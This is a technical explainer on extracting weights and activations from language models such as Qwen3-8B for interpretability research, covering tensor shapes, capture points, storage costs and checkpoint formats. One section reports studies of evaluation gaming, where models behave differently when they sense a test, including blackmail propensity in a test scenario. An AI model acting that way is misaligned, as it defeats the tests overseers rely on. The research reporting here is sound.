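# Extracting weights and activations from large neural networks for interpretability

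## What the tensors are and who can reach them

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. Unlike behavioural tests, which record a model's outputs for given inputs, it examines the numbers in between, and a large language model has billions of them. Before researchers can study these numbers, someone has to extract them, which means copying them from the model's files or from the program while it runs.

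Weights and activations are stored in tensors, which are arrays with any number of dimensions. A tensor's shape lists the size of each dimension, so a table with 5 rows and 4,096 columns has the shape [5, 4096]. Weights, also called parameters, are learned during training and saved in the model's files, and they don't change with the prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular input, and the software normally discards them within a fraction of a second.

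Anyone who has a model's weights can compute its activations for any prompt, but activations from a few prompts do not determine the weights, so access to activations alone is more limited.

Researchers studied both weights and activations long before today's language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, goes back to Elman, who in 1991 applied principal component analysis (which finds the directions along which data vary most) to the internal states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus developed ways to inspect the filters that the image classifier AlexNet had learned, and found edge detectors in the early layers and more complicated patterns in deeper ones.

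### One prompt through Qwen3-8B

Qwen3-8B, a language model Alibaba released in 2025, is convenient to trace. It is a transformer, a stack of identically structured blocks that each contain an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a plain feed-forward network). Its configuration file lists 36 blocks, a width of 4,096, an MLP width of 12,288, 32 query heads, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head, and a vocabulary of 151,936 entries. Almost every shape below follows from these figures.

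The tokeniser, a fixed program outside the network, cuts the prompt "The capital of France is" into five tokens and replaces each with an integer. The first tensor is therefore a list of five integers.

The software then looks up the five integers in the token embedding matrix, which has one row of 4,096 numbers for each vocabulary entry. It copies out the five matching rows as a tensor of shape [5, 4096]. This tensor is the starting value of the residual stream, which holds one vector for each token. Every later layer adds its output to these vectors. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state.

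If x is the residual stream on entering a block, the block computes

x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x″ = x′ + MLP(Norm(x′))

and passes x″ to the next block. The additions matter a good deal for what follows. After 36 blocks the residual stream equals the original embedding plus 72 separate contributions, and a researcher can record the running total or any one of the contributions.

Normalisation keeps the size of the numbers under control. Qwen3-8B uses a variant named RMSNorm, which divides each token's vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain:

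Norm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / √(mean of x² + ε)

Here g is a weight tensor of 4,096 gains and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The layer receives the normalised copy, but the residual stream itself stays unnormalised, so "the input to the attention layer" and "the residual stream before the attention layer" are different tensors of the same shape.

Attention moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each normalised vector into queries, keys and values, which the model splits into heads of 128 numbers each. Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four query heads share each set. The model normalises each head's queries and keys again, then rotates them by an angle that depends on the token's position. In each head, the score between token i and an earlier token j (or token i itself) is the dot product of query i with key j, divided by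 √128. A mask rules out later tokens, and a softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern, one 5 × 5 table for each of the 32 heads. Each head uses its weights to take a weighted average of the values. For example, at the position of "is", where the model has to predict the next word, a head could put most of its weight on "France" and so bring in information about France. A last matrix maps the joined output of all 32 heads back to width 4,096, and the block adds the result to the residual stream.

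The MLP works on each token separately. Two matrices each expand the normalised vector from 4,096 numbers to 12,288. The model applies the gating function z · sigmoid(z) to one result, then multiplies the output by the other result, coordinate by coordinate. The 12,288 products are the MLP neurons. A third matrix maps them back to 4,096 numbers for the second addition.

After the last block, the model normalises the residual stream a final time and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This produces a score, called a logit, for every vocabulary entry at every position. A softmax over the fifth row gives the probabilities for the word after "is". The other four rows give predictions for words already in the prompt.

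| Step | Weights it uses | Activation it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Token IDs | none | [5] |
| Token embedding | [151936, 4096] | [5, 4096] |
| *In each of 36 blocks:* | | |
| Normalisation before attention | [4096] | [5, 4096] |
| Queries | [4096, 4096] | [5, 32, 128] |
| Keys | [1024, 4096] | [5, 8, 128] |
| Values | [1024, 4096] | [5, 8, 128] |
| Query and key normalisation | [128] and [128] | same shapes as before |
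| Scores, then attention pattern | none | [32, 5, 5] |
| Weighted values | none | [5, 32, 128] |
| Attention output | [4096, 4096] | [5, 4096] |
| Normalisation before the MLP | [4096] | [5, 4096] |
| The two expansions | [12288, 4096] twice | [5, 12288] twice |
| MLP neurons | none | [5, 12288] |
| MLP output | [4096, 12288] | [5, 4096] |
| *After the last block:* | | |
| Final normalisation | [4096] | [5, 4096] |
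| Unembedding (logits) | [151936, 4096] | [5, 151936] |

The weight shapes list outputs before inputs, following the convention of PyTorch, the software library used for most of this research. In practice, code usually also adds a batch dimension at the front of every activation, so a single prompt gives a shape of [1, 5, 4096].

Six rows of the table show the same activation shape, [5, 4096]. The weighted values also take this shape once the software joins the 32 heads end to end, because 32 × 128 equals the width of 4,096. The number of heads times the head size equals the width in many other transformers, though not in all. Because these seven tensors can share a shape, a researcher who records the wrong one gets no error message.

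The shapes change when the model generates text. To continue after producing "Paris", it processes only that new token, because it has stored the keys and values of the first five. The hidden state is then [1, 4096] and the attention pattern is [32, 1, 6].

Adding up the middle column, with the block weights counted 36 times, gives 399 weight tensors and about 8.19 billion numbers, or 16.4 gigabytes at 16 bits each. About two thirds of the numbers are in the MLPs, less than a fifth are in attention, and nearly all the rest are in the embedding and unembedding matrices. The size of the weights is fixed, but activations grow with the text. One hidden state takes 8 kilobytes, so saving one per token takes 40 kilobytes for five tokens and about 8 terabytes for a billion.

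### What happens to the copies

In a typical study, researchers copy tensors, fit or compute something on the copies, and then test the result on the running model. To find out whether Qwen3-8B distinguishes true statements from false ones, a researcher might collect 1,000 labelled statements, run each through the model, and keep the hidden state at the last token after block 20. This gives a matrix of shape [1000, 4096]. Fitting a linear classifier to it takes seconds on a laptop. If the classifier does well on statements it was not fitted to, the researcher then changes the hidden state along the classifier's direction during a new run and checks whether the model's answers change accordingly.

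The main techniques differ in what they need from the first step:

- A probe, a small classifier that predicts a label, takes activations from one capture point with a label for each.
- A lens takes an intermediate hidden state and maps it to a distribution over the vocabulary, often by way of the model's own unembedding weights.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a very large unlabelled collection of activations from one capture point and learns to rebuild each from a few active directions.
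- An intervention takes a running model and a replacement for one of its activations, in the same shape as the original.

Only the last of these requires writing to tensors as well as reading them. In *NNsight and NDIF*, which presents software for such experiments, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) run the prompt "The truth is the" through Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, and set three MLP neurons in one block to the value 10 at the last token. The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth". In Qwen3-8B, the same edit would change three of the 12,288 coordinates in the "MLP neurons" row of the table. One prompt chosen for a demonstration is thin evidence, but it illustrates the test stage, in which the researcher changes a specific tensor and nothing else, then reads the effect from the logits.

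According to the same paper, nearly all work on the insides of trained networks involves researchers inserting their own code between the steps of the model's computation. The code may read activations, replace them, collect gradients (how much a small change in each number would change the output), alter weights, or train an extra model on the side. All of these require the ability to run code between the steps, which not everyone has.

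### Open weights, closed weights and evaluators

Who can extract a model's tensors depends on who holds its parameters. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the usual distinction between open-weight and closed-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. The parameters of a closed-weight model are private, and users can reach the model only through interfaces the developer controls.

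Anyone with the hardware can get every tensor in the table from an open-weight model such as Qwen3-8B. Larger models can be too big to run on local machines, so hosted services such as NDIF let researchers run experiments on open-weight models remotely.

An ordinary customer of a closed model can get at most what is listed in the bottom row of the table. Commercial APIs return text, and some also return probabilities for a handful of likely tokens. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that these services don't give scientists intermediate activations or gradients. Outsiders can therefore read what a developer publishes about the internals of its closed model, but they cannot repeat the measurements. Prompting the model to describe its own processing does not help, because the description is also model output.

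Outside evaluators given access by the developer are the intermediate case. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal, defines auditing as outside evaluation of a developer's systems and practices and outside verification of its safety and security claims, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". It focuses on closed-weight models, which outsiders cannot audit without the developer's help.

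The proposal advocates an access regime, which suggests that evaluators do not routinely have such access now. The phrase "non-public information" is also broad enough to cover internal test reports and interviews with safety staff, so an auditor could have a great deal of it without ever seeing an activation.

For interpretability, it helps to ask more narrowly whether the evaluator can run their own code between the steps of the model. A developer could allow this by giving the evaluator a copy of the weights, which is the most complete form of access and also the hardest to secure, because a leak can't be undone. It could also run the evaluator's code on its own machines and return only the requested tensors. Alternatively, its staff could do the extraction and pass on the results, but the evaluator would then have to trust that they captured the right tensor from the right model. An announcement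 that an outside group "had access" to a model usually leaves unclear which of these arrangements, if any, the group had.

### Which models researchers actually study

Model size, like permission, limits who can extract tensors. To try to measure its effect, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took 184 papers from a 2024 survey of interpretability research, noted the largest open-weight model in each, and looked up that model's MMLU score. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and random guessing earns about 25%. When a model had no recorded score, they interpolated one from its nearest neighbours. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, and only a small group studied models that scored 70% or above.

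More capable open-weight models were already available for much of that time, so the paper suggests that engineering and infrastructure were part of the obstacle. Running a model of 530 billion parameters at 16 bits takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, so the model has to be split across several machines, and the experimenter's code has to handle the split. This explanation is reasonable, but the survey's count doesn't establish it. A team may also choose a small old model because earlier papers have already mapped parts of it, or because the behaviour in question is simple enough to appear there.

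The figure describes the field up to 2024, and the best models open to extraction have become much better since. At the time of the survey, the strongest open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, and it trailed the best closed models. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. On cyber tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

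So a researcher outside the large companies can now take activations from a model that would have been at the frontier about half a year before, but doing so has also become more expensive. *GLM-5*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face about the predecessor that Z.ai released in February 2026, reports that the model has 744 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each block holds many alternative MLPs and sends each token through a few of them, so it uses only 40 billion parameters for any one token. All 744 billion still have to be in memory. At 16 bits each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, which is some ninety times the size of Qwen3-8B and more than eighteen 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. Software for capturing activations from models of this size now exists, which reduces the engineering work but doesn't lower the hardware cost.

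### Is the large model worth the trouble?

Studying a very large model is worthwhile if the behaviour of interest occurs only in models of that size. Read and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, provide the example that people now cite. They tested open-weight models for evaluation awareness, in which a model registers in its text or internal states that it is probably being tested, and evaluation gaming, in which it behaves differently as a result. They reported signs of gaming in GLM-5, on scenarios designed to elicit misconduct, and awareness in Kimi K2.5, a model of about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. In one such scenario, Kimi's propensity to commit blackmail was similar whether or not its output had suggested that the scenario might be a test, so its case counts only as awareness. They did not find the same phenomenon in smaller models.

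If that holds up, researchers need large models to study evaluation gaming, because they can't find its internal basis in a model that doesn't do it, however easy that model's activations are to extract. Evaluation gaming also matters more than most behaviours because it undermines the tests meant to catch other bad behaviour.

However, the result does not show that size is the cause, because GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 also differ from small models in training data and methods. The wording of the scenario matters too. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed various open-weight models on scenarios of this kind and found almost no voiced awareness in most of them. It found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, and that removing system prompt instructions that asked the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. It also studied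 models that act on awareness without voicing it. Because this can happen, a lack of voiced awareness in a small model is only weak evidence that the model is unaware.

Work from 2025 had argued that evaluation awareness rises with model size as a power law, across families of open-weight models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) revisits the claim with measurements inside 11 models: six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Google's Gemma 2 and two of Meta's Llama 3.2. It found no simple upward law within families. All 11 models are far smaller than GLM-5, so this does not contradict Read and colleagues, but it is a reason not to assume that a trend continues smoothly from small models to very large ones.

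The study's other finding is probably more useful for planning an extraction. In both Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the layer from which a linear method could best recover evaluation awareness moved from late in the smaller models to early in the larger ones. Someone who found the best layer in a small model, then captured activations at the same relative depth in a larger, more expensive one, would get the wrong layer.

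## Choosing which tensors to capture

Before running the model, researchers choose which layers and tokens to capture, the capture point (the place in the computation where they copy or replace a tensor), and whether to keep every vector or only an average. If they later need something they left out, they have to run the model again, but everything they save takes up disk space. It therefore helps to start from the research question and capture little more than is needed to answer it.

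### Where in the block

Most studies start with the residual stream. One block's output x″ is the next block's input x, so "after block 20" and "before block 21" refer to the same tensor.

The residual stream at a given depth contains all the information available to later blocks. Those blocks take their input only from the stream, so the hidden states of all tokens at that depth determine everything the model computes afterwards. If a detail of the prompt is missing from all of them, no later block can recover it. But the stream is a running sum of the embeddings and the layer outputs, so it doesn't show what each layer contributed.

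When tracing information to a layer, it is better to capture the attention or MLP output directly than to subtract one hidden state from the next, because the difference includes rounding error. Qwen3-8B computes in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 64 and 128, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.5 apart, so if an attention layer adds 0.3 to a coordinate of 100, the result is rounded to 100.5 and subtraction gives 0.5.

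In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only transformers on number sequences, corrupted some of the numbers, and studied how the models still arrived at the right continuation. They recorded each layer's attention output before it was added to the residual stream, and the residual stream after the addition. They then replaced activations in the corrupted run with those from the clean run and measured how much the logit of the right answer changed. At corrupted positions in the first layer, most of the effect came through the residual stream and little came from that layer's attention. Recording only the residual stream would not have let them separate these two routes. For five pretrained models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, they captured only the output of each block, which records less data but gives less detail.

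The attention output is a sum over 32 heads. To study one head, a researcher can capture its weighted values, which are 128 numbers per token, before the output matrix mixes the heads together. Multiplying these values by the head's 128 columns of the output matrix gives the head's contribution to the residual stream, which is 4,096 numbers per token. Because the matrix is the same for every prompt, the researcher can do this multiplication later, during analysis, and store only 1/32 as much data.

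MLP neurons suit studies of individual units, but their activation vector is three times as wide as the residual stream. They are also easy to miss in the code. OpenOneRec's *KSA-4B-base / modeling_qwen3.py*, a modified copy of the standard Qwen3 code, has modules for the two expansions (`gate_proj` and `up_proj`) and for the matrix that maps back (`down_proj`), but none for the neurons. The neurons are the input to `down_proj`, which has the same width as the outputs of `gate_proj` and `up_proj` but differs from both. To save disk space, a researcher can store x′, the residual stream between attention and MLP, and recompute the neurons from it using the model's weights.

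Queries and keys show which earlier tokens a head draws on, with some complications covered below. Router scores exist only in mixture-of-experts models, where a small matrix scores the alternative MLPs ("experts") and the scores determine which of them process each token. According to Hugging Face's *Hy3-preview* (2026), Tencent's Hy3-preview has 192 routed experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, plus one that is always active. Capturing its router scores therefore means storing only 192 numbers per token for each of these layers. The scores show which experts processed a token, but not what those experts computed.

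Software also limits the choice of tensors. The *nnterp* library (Dumas, 2025) gives the same names to the capture points of many models. It covers the inputs and outputs of blocks, attention layers and MLPs, but Dumas lists queries, keys, values, activations inside the MLP and router scores as future work.

### What "layer output" means

"Layer output" can mean the residual stream after a whole block or the contribution that one attention or MLP layer adds to it. Garg and Beck use the term in the first sense, while in a paper that treats attention and MLPs as separate layers, it means the contribution. Because the two tensors have the same shape, capturing the wrong one still gives plausible numbers.

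Documentation can also be ambiguous. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, a reference page for a widely used interpretability library, lists the name `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` twice, once as the residual stream after attention and once as the attention output. These differ by x, so one name can't refer to both. Anyone who needs x′ can instead capture the input to the normalisation before the MLP (`ln2.hook_in`), which the block's equations show is x′. The same page gives one older name, `hook_mlp_in`, to both the input of the MLP and its expanded intermediate layer. That mistake is less dangerous because it is easier to notice, since the first tensor has 4,096 coordinates and the second has 12,288.

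Inference engines, which speed up a model by merging steps, may not store the running total in a single tensor. In *qwen3 vl*, vLLM's code for a Qwen3 model that also processes images, the blocks pass on two tensors, `hidden_states` and `residual`, and the final normalisation takes both. A researcher who copies only `hidden_states` gets just part of the running total.

The same code can even capture different values after a library update. Dumas reports that since version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, Qwen and Llama blocks return a tensor instead of a tuple whose first element was that tensor. Existing code often took the first element of the output, which for a tensor of shape [8, 5, 4096] now selects the first of eight prompts and drops the other seven. According to Dumas, the change caused silent bugs in many experiments.

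### Which layers, and how to number them

The best depth can shift with model size, so a small pilot is worth running first. For 1,000 labelled statements, the last-token hidden states at all 37 depths of Qwen3-8B take up 303 megabytes. The researcher can fit a probe at each depth, choose one or two layers, and run the large capture only there. The final accuracy should be measured on statements that weren't used to choose the layers, because the best of 37 noisy scores usually overstates the accuracy of the probe at that layer.

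Pilots should include the early layers. Garg and Beck trained linear probes to predict whether a pretrained model would fail on a corrupted prompt, using only the hidden state after the first block. The probes reached a mean ROC-AUC of 0.78 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), a result that capturing only the middle layers would have missed. The probes may have picked up surface features of the damaged text, because the model has done so little processing by that point, but that could be enough for flagging risky inputs.

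Layer numbering also causes off-by-one errors. The *Model outputs* page of Hugging Face's Transformers documentation defines the list of hidden states as the embedding output followed by the output of each layer. For Qwen3-8B the list has 37 entries. Entry 0 is the embedding, and entry 20 is the residual stream after 20 blocks. The model's list of blocks also starts at zero but has no entry for the embedding, so the 20th block is `layers[19]`. If a researcher uses a probe to find a useful direction in entry 20 and then edits the output of `layers[20]`, the edit is one block too late.

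The last entry may come from before or after the final normalisation, depending on the software. In the forum thread *Last layer hidden state*, a user gets 13 hidden states from the 12-layer GPT-2 and asks which of the two the last one is. Hugging Face warns that some models normalise or otherwise process the last hidden state before returning it. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* explains that users can get the last block's output, without normalisation, by passing the number of layers as the layer number, which is 36 for its example model, Qwen3-8B. The two tools can therefore return different tensors for "hidden state 36". A lens that normalises an already normalised state applies the learned gains twice and distorts its predictions. Researchers can check for this by multiplying the state by the unembedding matrix. If the result matches the model's logits, the state was already normalised.

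### Which tokens

Qwen3-8B masks out later tokens, so a hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it. In "The capital of France is", the state at "capital" is the same whatever country follows. Many studies use the last token's state because it is the only one that can depend on the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from it.

The relevant computation doesn't always happen at the last token, though, and the right position to capture can depend on depth. In Garg and Beck's 10-layer model, replacing an activation at a corrupted position in the first layer had about 20 times the effect of replacing one at a clean position. By the fourth or fifth layer, the clean positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect was at the position that predicts the answer. Qwen3-32B and the other pretrained models showed the same broad shift,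 at depths that varied with the task. Capturing only the last token in early layers would have missed most of the corruption's effect there.

Chat templates shift token positions. A chat template is a fixed wrapper that marks who is speaking, and the usage example on Qwen's page for Qwen3-8B applies one with an option that also opens the model's reply. This lengthens the example prompt from five tokens to 13. The template adds three tokens before the prompt (a marker that opens the user's turn, the word "user" and a line break) and five after it (a marker that closes the turn, a line break, a marker that opens the reply, the word "assistant" and another line break). Counting from zero, "is" moves from position 4 to position 7, and the last position now holds a line break.

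That line break may still be a good place to read, since the whole question comes before it, but the model uses its hidden state to predict a different token. NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* notes that Qwen3's thinking mode is on by default, so the model generates a marked block of reasoning before it answers. At the last prompt position, it therefore predicts the marker that opens this block, and "Paris" comes much later. With thinking mode off, the template adds an empty reasoning block, which moves the last position by another four tokens. A probe fitted at the last token of plain text is therefore applied to a different kind of position when it is used at the last token of a chat prompt.

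Positions also shift when a tokeniser adds a special token at the start of each text. The Llama 3 and Gemma tokenisers do this, so every word is one place later than it would be if only the visible tokens were counted. Qwen3-8B's configuration file lists an ID for such a token, but its tokeniser doesn't add it by default. When prompts in a batch differ in length, the software pads the shorter ones, and if the padding is on the right, the last position of a short prompt contains no text. Saving the token IDs with the activations and searching them for the intended word avoids all of these errors.

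To study a model's reasoning, researchers need activations from the tokens it generates, but some tools don't save them. *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* (Schmitt-Ulms) points out that vLLM's extraction feature saves hidden states only for the prompt. A researcher can instead let the model finish its reply, then submit the prompt and reply together as a new prompt. Because the causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones, every token gets the same hidden state as before, apart from small rounding differences.

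### Keep, average or select

Saving activations for every token preserves the most options for later analysis, and some uses require it, such as training a sparse autoencoder on individual token states or finding where in a text something happens. Saving activations for only one token per prompt takes far less storage, but the researcher must know the right position in advance.

Averaging over tokens avoids that decision. The practice goes back to models like BERT, for which documentation from the software company Seldon advises that averaging often summarises a text better than the state of its designated summary token. In BERT every token can draw on every other. In Qwen3-8B the early tokens have no access to what comes later, so an average mixes states that cover the whole text with states that cover a few words. If only one token out of 200 carries the signal, averaging also shrinks it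 by a factor of 200. For a linear probe with weights w, the arithmetic is exact:

w · mean(h) = mean(w · h)

The probe's score on the average equals the average of its scores on the individual tokens. This works for a property spread over the whole text, such as its language, but not for detecting one deceptive sentence in a long reply. The highest token score would be more useful there, but it can't be recovered from a stored average. Averages should normally exclude template tokens and also start tokens, whose unusually large values can dominate the result.

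### Recomputing the attention pattern

Sometimes the tensor a researcher wants does not exist in the running program. The main case is attention patterns, which grow with the square of the text's length. For 8,192 tokens, the 32 patterns of one Qwen3-8B block contain 2.1 billion attention weights, or 4.3 gigabytes at 16 bits, and all 36 blocks come to 155 gigabytes. Moving patterns this large in and out of GPU memory is slow, so fast implementations such as FlashAttention avoid creating them.

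They do this with a fused kernel, a single GPU program that computes the scores, the softmax and the weighted average together. It works through the keys and values in small tiles. For each query it keeps the largest score so far (m), a running sum of exponentials (ℓ) and a running weighted sum of values (o). For a new tile with scores sⱼ and values vⱼ, it updates them as follows:

m′ = max(m, largest sⱼ)

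ℓ′ = exp(m − m′) · ℓ + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − m′)

o′ = exp(m − m′) · o + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − m′) · vⱼ

After the last tile, o/ℓ equals the weighted average that ordinary attention would give, apart from rounding. Each tile's scores exist only in the GPU's small on-chip memory, and the next tile's scores overwrite them. Project DMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, which compares the project's own capture tool with vLLM's, notes that neither can record attention scores or patterns from such kernels.

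One solution is to switch to the slower "eager" implementation, which writes the pattern out. Dumas's library requires this, and Dumas warns that its access to the pattern depends on details of the Transformers code and may break with new releases. The alternative is to leave the fast kernel alone, capture the queries and keys, and recompute the pattern later. For one head of Qwen3-8B, with qᵢ and kⱼ as the outputs of the query and key matrices, the calculation is:

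q̃ᵢ = R(i) · Norm(qᵢ) and k̃ⱼ = R(j) · Norm(kⱼ)

sᵢⱼ = q̃ᵢ · k̃ⱼ / √128 if j ≤ i, and −∞ if j > i

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

The −∞ is the causal mask. Norm is RMSNorm over the head's 128 coordinates, with one set of learned gains for queries and another for keys. With heads numbered from zero, query heads 0 to 3 use key head 0, heads 4 to 7 use key head 1, and so on. R(p) is the rotary position step. It pairs coordinate n with coordinate n + 64, for n from 0 to 63, and rotates each pair by the angle φ = p · 1,000,000^(−n/64):

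aₙ becomes aₙ cos φ − aₙ₊₆₄ sin φ

aₙ₊₆₄ becomes aₙ₊₆₄ cos φ + aₙ sin φ

The base of 1,000,000 comes from the configuration file. The positions of two tokens affect their score only through the distance between them, so numbering the positions from 0 or from 1 gives the same pattern, but deleting tokens from the middle changes it.

The researcher has to establish at which stage the tool captured the queries and keys. TransformerLens provides the outputs of the query and key matrices, which still need both normalisation and rotation. In vLLM's *qwen3 next*, code for a related model, one function returns queries and keys after both steps, and repeating those steps would make the attention scores wrong. To detect such a mistake, the researcher can multiply the recomputed attention pattern by the captured values and compare the result with the head's weighted values from the run. Checking that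 the pattern's rows sum to one would not reveal it, because softmax makes them sum to one whatever the scores are.

Queries and keys take about 10 kilobytes per token per block, so for 8,192 tokens they take 84 megabytes per block, while the attention patterns would take 4.3 gigabytes. To see which tokens the last position attends to, a researcher needs only that position's query and all the keys.

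### How much data a capture makes

For tensors of equal width, the volume is a simple product:

bytes = tokens × capture points × width × bytes per number

In Schmitt-Ulms's worked example for Qwen3-8B, capturing 8,192 tokens at four layers, with a width of 4,096 and two bytes per number, produces 268 megabytes. That is already too much to send back in the response to a single request. One layer over 100 million tokens, the sort of collection a sparse autoencoder needs, takes about 0.8 terabytes, and all 37 hidden-state positions take about 30 terabytes. The MLP neurons of all 36 blocks would take 88 terabytes for the same text.

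When the capture points differ in width, the formula uses the sum of their widths. Project DMX compared a broad capture with all 37 hidden states on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model that also has 36 blocks. The broad capture, made with the project's own tool, included queries, keys, values, MLP inputs and outputs, and logits. It produced about 13 times as much data per token as the hidden states. At a similar ratio, a broad capture of Qwen3-8B would take up roughly 400 terabytes for 100 million tokens.

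Tensor sizes should come from the model's own configuration file. Hugging Face's default settings for the Qwen3 family list 32 layers and 32 key-value heads, but Qwen3-8B has 36 and 8. An estimate based on the defaults would leave out four hidden states and make the keys four times too large.

In practice, the number of tokens is the easiest term to reduce, because many questions require only one position per prompt. The sizes below assume 16-bit numbers. All except the router scores are for Qwen3-8B.

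| Research question | Smallest sufficient capture | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Can a probe tell true statements from false ones? | Hidden state at the last token, one layer (all 37 depths in a pilot) | 8 KB per statement (303 KB in the pilot) |
| How does the next-word prediction form with depth? | Hidden states at the predicting position, all 37 depths | 303 KB per prompt |
| Which layer adds a piece of information? | 36 attention outputs and 36 MLP outputs at one position | 590 KB per prompt |
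| Which features recur across many texts? | Hidden states at every token, one layer | 8 KB per token |
| Which earlier tokens does one head draw on? | One query, and the keys of all tokens up to it | 256 bytes per vector |
| Which texts activate one MLP neuron? | That neuron's value at every token | 2 bytes per token |
| Which experts process which tokens? | Router scores (Hy3-preview) | 384 bytes per token per layer |

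## Reading weights from a checkpoint

Weights are easier to extract than activations because they are already in the checkpoint, so you don't have to run the model. A laptop without a GPU is enough, and it can read a single row of a matrix without loading the rest of Qwen3-8B's 16 gigabytes.

### The safetensors format

Qwen3-8B, like most open-weight models today, comes in safetensors files. PyTorch's older default format, pickle, can run arbitrary code on the computer that opens the file, and Hugging Face created safetensors mainly to remove that risk. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, each file has three parts:

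1. Eight bytes hold N, the length of the header, as an integer with the least significant byte first.
2. N bytes of JSON text list each tensor's name, number type, shape and two offsets, BEGIN and END.
3. The rest of the file is the raw numbers, with no gaps between tensors.

The offsets count from the start of the third part, so a tensor's first byte is at position 8 + N + BEGIN in the file. The numbers are in row-major order, which means all of row 0, then all of row 1, and so on. In a matrix with C columns and b bytes per number, the entry in row i and column j therefore starts at

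8 + N + BEGIN + (i · C + j) · b

A program that forgets the 8 + N will usually still return numbers, just the wrong ones.

The Qwen3-8B checkpoint stores its weights in bfloat16, which some numerical software can't read. A bfloat16 value is the upper half of a 32-bit float, so appending 16 zero bits converts it exactly. For example, the hexadecimal value 3F80 becomes 3F800000, which is 1.0.

Developers usually split a large checkpoint into several files, called shards. Qwen3-8B has five, and a small index file maps each tensor name to the shard that contains it. The type definitions in *parse safetensors metadata*, Hugging Face's code for reading these files, show that the index holds no shapes or offsets, so a program must still get them from the shard's header.

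A block can be split across shards. In Qwen's index for Qwen3-8B-Base, the version of the model before finetuning, the attention matrices and `gate_proj` of `layers.17` are in the second file, but `up_proj` and `down_proj` are in the third. The index also gives a total size about 2 megabytes larger than the five files combined. The discrepancy is harmless, but it's a good reason to take sizes from the headers.

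Some checkpoints contain tensors that aren't weights. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* lists 137,022,720 numbers in the file for GPT-2, a model with about 124.4 million parameters. The difference is exactly the size of one 1,024 × 1,024 causal mask for each of GPT-2's 12 blocks.

### Reading one row or one head

The last shard of Qwen3-8B-Base contains only the unembedding matrix. The matrix takes 151,936 × 4,096 × 2 = 1,244,659,712 bytes and the file is 1,244,659,840 bytes long, which leaves 128 bytes for the length field and header. The row for token ID 1,000 starts at byte 128 + 1,000 × 8,192 = 8,192,128 and ends at byte 8,200,319.

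A researcher can fetch those 8 kilobytes over the internet without downloading the whole file, because web servers can return a chosen range of bytes. Hugging Face provides a short Python script that requests bytes 0 to 7, works out N, and then requests the header. A third request can fetch the row.

For files on disk, the `safe_open` and `get_slice` functions described in Hugging Face's *Safetensors* documentation calculate the byte offsets. To read query head 5 in `layers.20`, counting heads from zero, one opens the third shard and takes rows 640 to 767 of `q_proj`. These rows occupy 1,048,576 contiguous bytes, starting 5,242,880 bytes into the tensor.

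Other parts of the model are less convenient to read, because a head or a neuron is sometimes a set of columns:

| Part of Qwen3-8B | Where it starts within the tensor | What has to be read |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary entry t in the unembedding | 8,192 · t | One run of 8 KB |
| Query head h in `q_proj` | 1,048,576 · h | One run of 1 MB |
| Key head k in `k_proj`, or value head k in `v_proj` | 1,048,576 · k | One run of 1 MB |
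| Head h in the attention output matrix `o_proj` | 256 · h, then every 8,192 bytes | 4,096 runs of 256 bytes |
| Input side of MLP neuron n, in `gate_proj` and `up_proj` | 8,192 · n | One run of 8 KB in each |
| Output side of MLP neuron n, in `down_proj` | 2 · n, then every 24,576 bytes | 4,096 runs of 2 bytes |

When the part of a matrix you need is scattered over thousands of short runs of bytes, it's generally faster to read the whole matrix (34 megabytes for `o_proj`, 101 for `down_proj`) and discard the rest.

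Partial reading also speeds up loading onto several GPUs, since each process needs to read only its own share of the weights. Hugging Face reports that this cut the loading time for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, from ten minutes to 45 seconds on eight GPUs.

### Undoing the storage layout

Qwen3-8B stores its query, key and value matrices separately, as 16-bit numbers, with the output dimension before the input dimension. Many other checkpoints differ in at least one of these ways, and the researcher has to convert the weights to a common format before comparing or multiplying them.

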